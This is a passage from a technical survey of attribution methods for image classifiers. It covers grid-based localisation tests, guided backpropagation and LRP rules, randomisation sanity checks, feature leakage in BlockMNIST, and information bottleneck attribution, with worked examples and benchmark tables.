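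Occlusion and RISE both hide parts of the input. Occlusion slides a small patch over the image and records how the class score changes. It did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. It did slightly worse at later layers, where the patch covers a larger share of the grid and overlaps more neighbouring cells. RISE hides many regions at once with random masks and did poorly in every set-up. A pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels that affect the score, and averaging over 1,000 masks did not remove this effect.

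Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the best GridPG results at every layer. It starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The best version used the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions, in most convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues then varied a parameter, γ, that sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. LRP localised poorly at values up to 0.01 and well from 0.1 upwards. They argue that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs that the attributions had near the last layer, where localisation is easy. Ignoring them also leaves part of the network's computation out of the map.

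They also built a network on which z⁺ fails. Suppose the connected features add 3 to a class score, and the activations in the disconnected cells sum to 9. A new layer passes on the 3 and adds two units with the values 9 and −9, which cancel in the next layer. The score is still 3 and still cannot depend on the disconnected cells. But z⁺ ignores the −9 and divides the credit in proportion to 3 and 9, so three quarters of it goes to the disconnected cells. Gradient times input gives those cells zero credit, because the gradients through the two units also cancel.

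The head can change GridPG results even when the attribution method stays the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) added the same vector to the weights of every class in a linear head. This shifts all the class scores for an image by the same amount, which softmax cancels out, so the probabilities do not change. Yet LRP maps for the two heads had GridPG scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. Gairola and colleagues call the heads functionally equivalent. The probabilities are the same, but the class scores differ, so each map could accurately reflect the scores of its own head. Training the head with binary cross-entropy, a loss that is calculated separately for each class and so is affected by such shifts, gave better localised maps.

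### Comparing methods at the same depth

People usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients at the input, so Grad-CAM has to account only for the head and Integrated Gradients for the whole network. The features at the last layer have also partly separated objects from each other. Comparing the methods at these layers therefore confounds the quality of each method with the difficulty of its task.

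On all seven networks, localisation by Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved steadily from the input to the last layer, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM localised poorly except near the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from the layer at which people apply it. If a coarse map is enough, one could use gradient times input at the last layer, which localises about as well as Grad-CAM and also passes DiFull.

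Resolution can distort a comparison in a similar way. In the ordinary pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that maps made of large uniform patches have hundreds or thousands of pixels tied for the highest value, any of which can score the hit. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which produce such maps. Averaging every map over 16×16-pixel cells brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

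### Smoothing the gradient maps

Rao and colleagues found that blurring a finished map can close much of the gap in localisation between attributions computed at the input and those computed at deeper layers. They replaced each attribution with a Gaussian-weighted average of its surroundings. With a window 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel grid, Integrated Gradients at the input localised better on VGG11 and VGG19 than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The DiFull score dropped slightly because the blur spreads some attribution across the borders between images.

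The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. Blurring with a 129-pixel window raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

For gradient times input, blurring helped on the VGGs but not on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that centres a layer's values around zero. The sign of a value then no longer indicates whether it supports the class, and that information moves into the bias terms, which gradient times input leaves out. They tested this on VGGs with batch normalisation, and blurring brought no systematic improvement on those either.

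Blurring can help because it combines the attributions of neighbouring pixels. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input values of all pixels add up to the class score. If each part of the score depends on a small area, summing the attributions over that area gives its contribution to the score, and the positive and negative values of neighbouring pixels cancel. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, trace much of the noise to max pooling, which sends the gradient only to the largest value in each block and leaves a checkerboard pattern. The pattern also appeared in an untrained ResNet50, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced it.

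Muzellec and colleagues then checked whether the fine detail carried information about the network. They used the gradient, with and without its high frequencies, to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. Predictions from the filtered gradient were almost as accurate as those from the full one. This is better evidence for smoothing than a higher GridPG score, because it compares the gradient with the network's behaviour rather than with the position of an object. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, which gives a more general reason for the noise.

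### Best and worst cases

A paper can show only a few maps, and a careful choice can make any method look good. Rao and colleagues developed AggAtt (aggregate attribution) to show a method's behaviour over the whole test set. They take all the maps for one grid position, sort them by localisation score, and average them within six groups. Averaging works because the correct cell is in the same place on every grid. The groups are the top 2%, the next 3%, the 45% on each side of the median, the next 3%, and the bottom 2%. The end groups are small because most methods behaved consistently in the middle of the ranking and differed at the extremes.

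On DiFull, Grad-CAM's average maps have two bright corners, one for each photograph of the repeated class. RISE localises well in about half the images and is noisy in the rest. On GridPG, every method has some bad cases. In the worst groups for Grad-CAM and gradient times input at the last layer, the credit often falls on class-like features in other cells. Rao and colleagues note that the network may use those features, and GridPG cannot show whether it does.

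### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

In DiFull, a cell is irrelevant because no pathway connects it to the score. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a region uninformative through the data alone, so nothing in the network prevents that region from affecting the score. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern.

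Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the null block to zero almost never changed their predictions. But the gradients of a standard ResNet18 and of a simpler fully connected network highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make it misclassify them. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit but not the null block.

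They attribute the difference to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on it highlighted only the digit. Accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, so the networks had learned to use digits only at the top.

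A small example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an image has ten values. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five values classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are 0 in this image. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. One of the classifiers that separate the classes by the largest margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero elsewhere. In an experiment with ten values, a standard network's gradient followed this pattern, while an adversarially trained network's gradient was large only at the position that held the signal.

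The gradient in this example is correct if "drives the decision" means that small changes alter the score, since a signal in any of the five positions would affect it. But it could mislead a user who reads the gradient as showing where the score came from. Shah and colleagues agree that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a user could conclude that the null pattern itself matters.

Multiplying by the input would clear the empty positions in the example, but BlockMNIST's null block is not empty. Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion also marked the null block. The occlusion result complicates the claim that the networks use only the digit, because occlusion measures actual changes in the score. Setting the null block to zero did not change the predicted class, but it may have changed the class score. The attribution to the null block may therefore partly reflect real dependence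 on it.

Later work disagrees about what causes leakage. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) treats it as a flaw in the network and reduces it by editing the weights. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, also consider it a flaw in the network. They measured leakage as the size of the Integrated Gradients map in the null block. It was 3.657 for a standard network and 2.313 after a strong form of adversarial training, a 37% reduction. Penalising large gradients made a network more robust to attacks but left leakage at 3.461, so they conclude that robustness is not enough to prevent it. Their measure does not adjust for the size of the class scores, so a network with smaller scores would also appear to leak less. DiFull avoids the dispute about cause because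 any credit in a disconnected cell must be an error of the attribution method.

### Does a rewired network represent ordinary ones?

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can seem artificial, since typical networks do not have disconnected cells. They address this with DiPart, which leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. The results were very similar to those on DiFull. The main difference was that the gradient-based maps showed a narrow band of credit around the correct cell, where receptive fields overlap.

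DiPart still has a separate head for each cell, which matters for Grad-CAM. An ordinary ResNet averages its features over the whole grid, so if two cells show the same class, both contribute to the score and crediting both is correct. Grad-CAM's failure on the rewired ResNets therefore does not carry over to standard ones. It is more relevant to networks such as VGG, whose heads have different weights for different locations. As a practical case, Rao and colleagues mention models that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image.

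Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, defend the use of artificial networks to test attribution methods. They argue that if a method is supposed to work on any network of a certain kind, a single failure on such a network refutes the claim. They consider designed data alone insufficient, because in one of their experiments a trained network reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the image, which they had meant to be relevant. They therefore also set the weights by hand, in a 17-layer network that counts pixels of given colours. They accept that evaluating methods only on designed networks might give biased results, so they use the test to reject methods and not to rank those that pass.

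## Guided backpropagation and other filtered gradients

Guided backpropagation filters the signal that travels back from the class score to the pixels. It leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas the masked VGG and the image grids restrict what can reach the class score. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the plain gradient of a VGG-16 looks like noise. Guided backpropagation produces a clean drawing of the cat, but the drawing is almost the same for any other class.

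### Three rules at a ReLU

Let z be the number that a ReLU receives when the network classifies an image. In the backward pass, a signal R arrives at the same unit from the layer above. In ordinary backpropagation, R is the rate at which the class score would change with the unit's output. Three methods differ in when they let R continue towards the pixels:

| Method | Signal passed on | z = 2, R = 3 | z = 2, R = −3 | z = −1, R = 3 |
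|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With z = 2 and R = −3, the unit is on and a higher output would lower the class score. The plain gradient passes on the −3, while the other two methods replace it with zero.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the plain gradient as an attribution map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead wanted to see which pattern in an image excites a single unit, so they ran the layers in reverse to rebuild that pattern. They removed negative values from the rebuilt maps because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU. They also recorded the position of each maximum in the max-pooling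 layers and used these "switches" to put the signal back in the right place.

In a network without pooling, which has no switches, the deconvolutional network gives no recognisable picture for the higher layers. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation to solve this problem, and noted that neither method computes a true gradient.

The pattern that excites a unit may not determine the predicted class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature in the fifth layer was the text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

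The filter removes evidence against the class from the map, as a small network shows. Let the class score be 5h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the pixels x₁ and x₂ both equal 1. The score is 2 and the gradient is (5, −3), but guided backpropagation gives (5, 0). If the weight of −3 becomes −30, the score falls to −25, but the guided map is still (5, 0). The filter doesn't change the classifier, so accuracy is unaffected.

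However, the filter cannot create connections. A weight of zero stops the signal under all three rules, as in HiResCAM, so none of them would assign attribution to the unseen rows of the masked VGG. FGVis and ClipGrad also filter gradients, but to optimise a mask.

### Why the filtered maps look like the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, all with random normal weights. They proved that with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image.

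Consider one patch of the image, y, and N filters w₁, …, w_N. Let vᵢ be the weight that connects filter i at this position to the class score. Up to scaling, the signal that arrives back at the patch is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

Here h(v) = v for the plain gradient and h(v) = max(0, v) for guided backpropagation. The last factor keeps only the filters that were on, those within 90 degrees of the patch y. If their multipliers are all positive, their components perpendicular to y cancel in the sum, leaving a copy of the patch. With the plain gradient, about half of the multipliers are negative, so the components along y cancel too, leaving noise. The class affects the map only through the weights vᵢ. The positive parts of these weights have the same average for every class, so the guided map does too.

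When the filters are small, a realistic number of them is enough to copy the image closely. Nie and colleagues estimate that this takes around 1,000 filters of size 3×3 for a colour image. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

The deconvolutional network produces noise in this simple case because it ignores which filters were active. Max pooling restores that information, since the largest value in a block usually comes from an active filter. With pooling added, the deconvolutional network also reproduced the cat.

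In a trained network, the first filters respond mostly to edges and later layers ignore more of the background, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues tested whether the class affects that part. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. They also kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights, which again left the guided map almost unchanged.

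The guided map therefore shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but not how the last layers use those parts to choose a class.

### Tests with random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests that apply to any attribution method. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the last layer to the first and one layer at a time. They randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps.

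The second test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from a new network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ between the two networks.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to the guided maps.

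When the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through even when the gradient is random, and a person looking at the map could easily miss that it has changed.

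In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Those layers do affect the map, as Nie and colleagues also found when they blurred it by randomising only the first layer of a trained VGG-16. The maps' failure to reflect the network's weights concerns the later layers.

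### Relevance propagation and the rank-one argument

The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ in how a unit divides its share of the class score, called its relevance, among its inputs. Let aᵢ be the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight into unit j of the next layer, and Rⱼ the relevance that unit j has to share. The basic rule, LRP-z, divides Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ:

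$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In a ReLU network without biases, this gives the same map as gradient times input, including the noise. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

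The superscripts stand for the sizes of the positive and negative parts. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 2. LRP-z assigns them relevances of 3 and −1, the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns 4 and −2, and z⁺ assigns 2 and 0. All three pairs add up to 2, so completeness is no basis for choosing between the rules.

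For a given image, the z⁺ rule multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer. The map is the product of these matrices applied to a vector that selects the class. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this product approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can then change only the map's scale or sign. Normalising the map for display removes the scale.

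The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] shows how quickly this can happen. Let (1, 0) select one class and (0, 1) the other:

| Multiplications | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each result mixes the matrix's columns in non-negative amounts, so it lies between them, and every multiplication narrows the range of possible directions. Negative entries can prevent this narrowing, but they don't always. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] rotates vectors by 45 degrees, and after three multiplications the two classes give (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), which are still at right angles. Three multiplications by [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] instead give (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are nearly the same map with the signs reversed.

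The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A convolution with 1×1 filters does not mix locations, so the directions converge only within each location. With overlapping 3×3 filters, convergence across the image is slower than in fully connected layers.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. They started with two random relevance vectors at a late layer, sent both back by the same rule, and compared their directions on the way to the pixels:

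| Rule | Does the proof apply? | Result on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | Yes | Converges |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | No, the matrices have negative entries | Converges |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolutional network | No, the rules are not linear | Converges |
| LRP-z | No | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | No | Does not converge |

The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for the converging rules. The plain gradient and DeepLIFT do not converge. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged.

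For one photograph, the z⁺ rule produced almost identical maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores. A user who saw only one of the maps would have had no reason to doubt it.

LRP localised best in the grid tests of Rao and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this, but their best version used z⁺ only in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture, with LRP-z in the fully connected layers. On VGG-16, changing the class could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but could not change the details within them. This is enough to pick out the right photograph in a grid. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

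Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for guided backpropagation and z⁺. Both rules drop terms that point away from the activations, so the signal aligns more closely with the input at each layer. Their version of the reconstruction theorem assumes only that the weights are random and have no preferred direction. In a VGG-16 whose weights had preferred directions, the maps resembled the image less, as the theory predicts.

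They also argue against the rank-one explanation. When they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, much of the map disappeared, although random weights in the same layers had left it intact. So some changes to the top layers do affect the maps. This does not refute the proof, because its conditions rule out columns of zeros, and zeroing so many weights may create them.

### Problems with the randomisation tests

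In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the methods that do worst on randomisation tests can do well on other tests. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

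They attribute the discrepancy partly to SSIM, the usual similarity measure. SSIM depends on how the two maps vary together, so unrelated noise gets a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the weights, and a noisy method appears more sensitive than it is.

The second reason is that randomising the upper layers does not erase everything the network computes. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the score depend on it, and a correct map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a unit with random normal weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.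 In ResNets, skip connections also carry information around a randomised layer. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a correct map should not change much either.

Zheng and colleagues questioned the role of strong activations. In the higher layers of VGG-16, they sent back a signal from only the weakest 10% of active units and got almost the same map as they did from the strongest 10%.

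The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This is compatible with partial reconstruction, since training may lead the convolutional layers to drop the irrelevant object.

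Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the map at all, but they object to using it to rank methods that pass. Their occlusion result does not show that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the class, though. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and hiding it lowers the score for the correct class, so a map that marks this object for every class does well on the occlusion test. The comparison between cat and spaniel reveals the fault because it compares maps for two classes in the same picture.

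### Newer backward rules

Some recent methods try to reduce the noise without discarding negative signals. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, start from the fact that, for any one image, a ReLU network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. They call these weights the pullback. In a network with ReLUs and max pooling, the pullback equals the gradient, so they soften the gates in the backward pass.

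A softened gate multiplies the signal by Φ(z/τ) instead of by 1 or 0, where z is the unit's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets the softness. With τ = 0.6, a setting used for ReLUs, a unit with z = 2 passes on nearly the whole signal, one with z = −0.2 passes on 37%, and one with z = −1 passes on 5%, whether the signal is positive or negative. The gate is softened because a slightly different image might have switched on a unit that was nearly on. It approximates an average over such images if the inputs to the units vary normally and independently. However, the weights no longer reproduce the class score exactly.

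Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with softened pullbacks in four methods and tested them on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Results improved in 46 of 60 comparisons, got worse in seven and were inconclusive in seven. On ResNet50, the correlation between the attributions and the effect of changing the pixels rose from 0.24 to 0.39, and the maps became much more stable under small changes to the image. When the researchers averaged over noisy copies of the image, the same correlation was 0.33 with either gradients or pullbacks. Softening may therefore have much the same effect as averaging, with far less computation.

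One of the four methods, PullbackAscent, changes the image in five small steps to raise the class score and uses the total change as the map. It can draw an ostrich's neck and beak into a photograph with no ostrich. Such a map shows changes that would raise the score, not necessarily features that contributed to it. Its maps for different classes were also more alike than those of the equivalent gradient method (on ResNet50, a similarity of 0.21 compared with 0.002). Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because classes share visual features, but they did not test that explanation separately.

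*Playing the network backward* describes rules for the backward pass as games between two players. A token starts at the class score and moves towards the pixels, one layer at a time. It stops at any ReLU that is off, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. A pixel's attribution is the weighted number of times the token reaches it on the first player's turn, minus the weighted number on the second player's turn. With optimal play, the attribution equals the gradient.

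In the earlier example with the score 5h₁ − 3h₂, the token moves to h₁ with probability 5/8 and to h₂ with probability 3/8, and every path has weight 8. The first player gets 5 at x₁ and the second gets 3 at x₂, so the result is (5, −3). Guided backpropagation would remove the second path. A variant of the game in which the players choose their routes partly at random gives the αβ rules.

This lets us compare the paths as well as the maps. As random weights replaced the trained ones, the distribution of paths changed sharply at the first random layer, even where the maps stayed similar. The maps still fail the randomisation test because the method loses the paths' information about the weights when it adds the paths up into one number per pixel.

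The game also has a setting that concentrates the token on the strongest routes, though this can hide background that the classifier uses. On VGG-16, the version tuned for localisation placed 69% of its attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 61% for the best existing method, an LRP rule. On ResNet-50 the lead was only 72% to 71%. The LRP rules did better on both networks in a pixel-removal test.

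## Adding noise to or pruning a trained network

Guided backpropagation changes only the signal that travels back to the pixels. Two other approaches restrict the forward pass of a trained network, without changing its weights, to find a small part of the computation that still produces the right class. One replaces features with noise, and the other switches units off. In the masked VGG and the image grids, the researchers fixed the restriction in advance, so they knew which pixels could not affect the score. These two approaches instead search for a restriction for each image, and it is less obvious what the restriction they find means.

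### Replacing features with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA). It takes the feature maps R of one middle layer and passes on a mixture of features and noise:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$$

The mask λ has a number between 0 and 1 for every value in R. A value passes unchanged where λ = 1 and is replaced by noise where λ = 0. The noise has the same mean and variance as that feature has over many images, so that later layers get inputs in their usual range. The match is imperfect when λ is between 0 and 1, since an equal mixture of independent signal and noise has half the variance.

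An optimiser then adjusts λ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second estimates how much information about R gets through. It does this by comparing the distribution of each mixed value with that of pure noise. For a feature value that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the estimate in bits is

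$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2}\right]$$

At λ = 0.5, IBA assigns 1.2 bits to a value two standard deviations from its mean and 0.5 bits to a value exactly at its mean. At λ = 0.9, it assigns them 4.9 and 2.6 bits, so unusual activations get more bits for the same mask. To make the map, IBA adds up the bits over all feature maps at each location and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

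The weight β controls how strongly information is penalised. Because the second term is a sum over all k values in the layer, Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/k, and 10/k worked best. At 1000/k the optimiser discards all information, which leaves a uniform map and a probability of zero for the correct class. Unlike other attribution methods, this one measures attribution in bits, which Schulz and colleagues hope to use to compare images and networks. Such comparisons need a fixed β, because raising it from 1/k to 10/k on ResNet-50 cut the estimated information by 60%.

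IBA has two versions. The per-image version starts with λ at about 0.993, so that nearly everything passes, and takes ten optimisation steps on ten noisy copies of the image. It also blurs the mask at each step to prevent the grid pattern that pooling and filters that skip positions would otherwise leave in the map. For the trained version, Schulz and colleagues trained a small second network on the whole training set to predict the mask from feature maps at several depths. This version needs no optimisation for a new image, but they recommend the per-image version because it performs better.

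### The guarantee for regions near zero

The exact amount of information that gets through depends on the distribution of Z over all images, which is intractable. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simpler distribution, Q, in which every value is normal and independent of the others. The true information I[R, Z] is then

$$I[R,Z] = \mathcal{L}_I - D_{KL}\big[P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big]$$

The last term measures how far Q is from the true distribution and can't be negative. The estimate therefore never falls below the true value, however poor the approximation. If the estimate is zero for a region, no information from that region passed through, and the network could predict the class without it.

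Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. The guarantee also applies only if the network still gives the class with the noise added, which a user has to check. If a region is near zero but not exactly zero, the guarantee shows that little information got through, but the class may depend on that information. The guarantee also covers locations on the layer's grid rather than pixels, so a pixel underneath a blank location can still have an effect through neighbouring locations.

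Redundant evidence is another problem. If a photograph shows two dogs, the optimiser may discard one of them. The network can do without that dog only because the other remains. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the per-image version may discard some of the evidence in such pictures, and that its maps vary slightly from run to run.

### Tests against ten baselines

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the degradation test, they replaced square tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting with the highest-ranked tiles and once with the lowest-ranked. The score is the area between the two probability curves. In the box test, they took the n highest-scoring pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the annotated box, and measured how many fell inside it. They used 11,849 images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture.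 Higher is better in every column:

| Method | ResNet-50, box | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, box | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, per image (β = 10/k) | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| IBA, trained (β = 10/k) | 0.484 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.437 | 0.490 | 0.536 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.419 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
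| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.399 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Random order | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The per-image version had the best result in five of the six settings and narrowly lost the other to Guided Grad-CAM. Its largest lead is in the box test, which measures agreement with people. The degradation test is closer to measuring consistency, but removing the lowest-ranked tiles first favours methods that find a region sufficient for the class, which is what IBA optimises for. The runner-up in the degradation test failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a high degradation score is weak evidence that a map reflects the whole network. IBA did respond to randomisation, however. When Schulz and colleagues gave the last layer random weights, the similarity between the old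 and new maps dropped by about 0.4.

### The choice of layer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found that no layer is well suited to making a detailed map with IBA. Late layers have coarse grids, and enlarging them is only an approximation. IBA also assumes that a layer's values are independent and normally distributed, which is less accurate in early layers, so there it overestimates the information and the optimiser removes too much. When they applied IBA to a photograph of a broom, the broom faded from the map as they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer of VGG-16.

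Their solution, InputIBA, starts with an ordinary bottleneck at a late layer. It then searches for a pixel mask that produces the same distribution of late features, and uses this mask as the starting assumption for a second bottleneck on the image itself. InputIBA scored 0.476 for concentration of credit inside annotated boxes, compared with 0.356 for IBA, and had the best insertion and deletion results on ImageNet, but each map took 24 seconds. The box measure is again a poor guide to consistency, because guided backpropagation scored 0.421 on it, well above IBA.

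The choice of layer also affects which object the attribution map highlights. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied IBA to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of with convolutional filters. For one decision, a bottleneck at the second layer highlighted a barrel, while those at the fifth and eighth layers highlighted different parts of the wheels. No layer stood out when they counted which one gave the best insertion and deletion scores for each image.

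All of these maps can satisfy the guarantee, since each shows what is sufficient at its own layer. Hong and colleagues therefore use one mask for several layers at once, with a single number for each patch. They penalise the information only at the first of these layers, arguing that noise at later layers can only reduce it further. On ViT-B, a widely used transformer, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the network's score to 16.6, compared with 21.0 for IBA. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels left it at 73.7, compared with 68.8. The shared mask also distinguished classes much better. On synthetic bird pictures with known parts, a test of whether the map for a class marks the parts that belong to it rose from 71.7 to 98.2 out of 100. The time per map hardly changed.

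Other researchers have applied IBA to video classifiers (*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, 2025) and to models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a text. CLIP has no class labels, so *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) uses the text as the target when masking the image, and the image as the target when masking the text. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) objects that the sampled noise makes the maps partly random and that changing β can change the explanation entirely. It proposes a bottleneck without noise. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), this method improved text attributions by nearly 59% and ran about 64% faster.

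### Pruning and inactive units

Pruning restricts a network more bluntly, by setting the outputs of selected units to zero. Let a be the outputs of all units for an image x, and let m be a mask of zeros and ones. The pruning objective is to keep at most κ units while changing the network's output Φ as little as possible:

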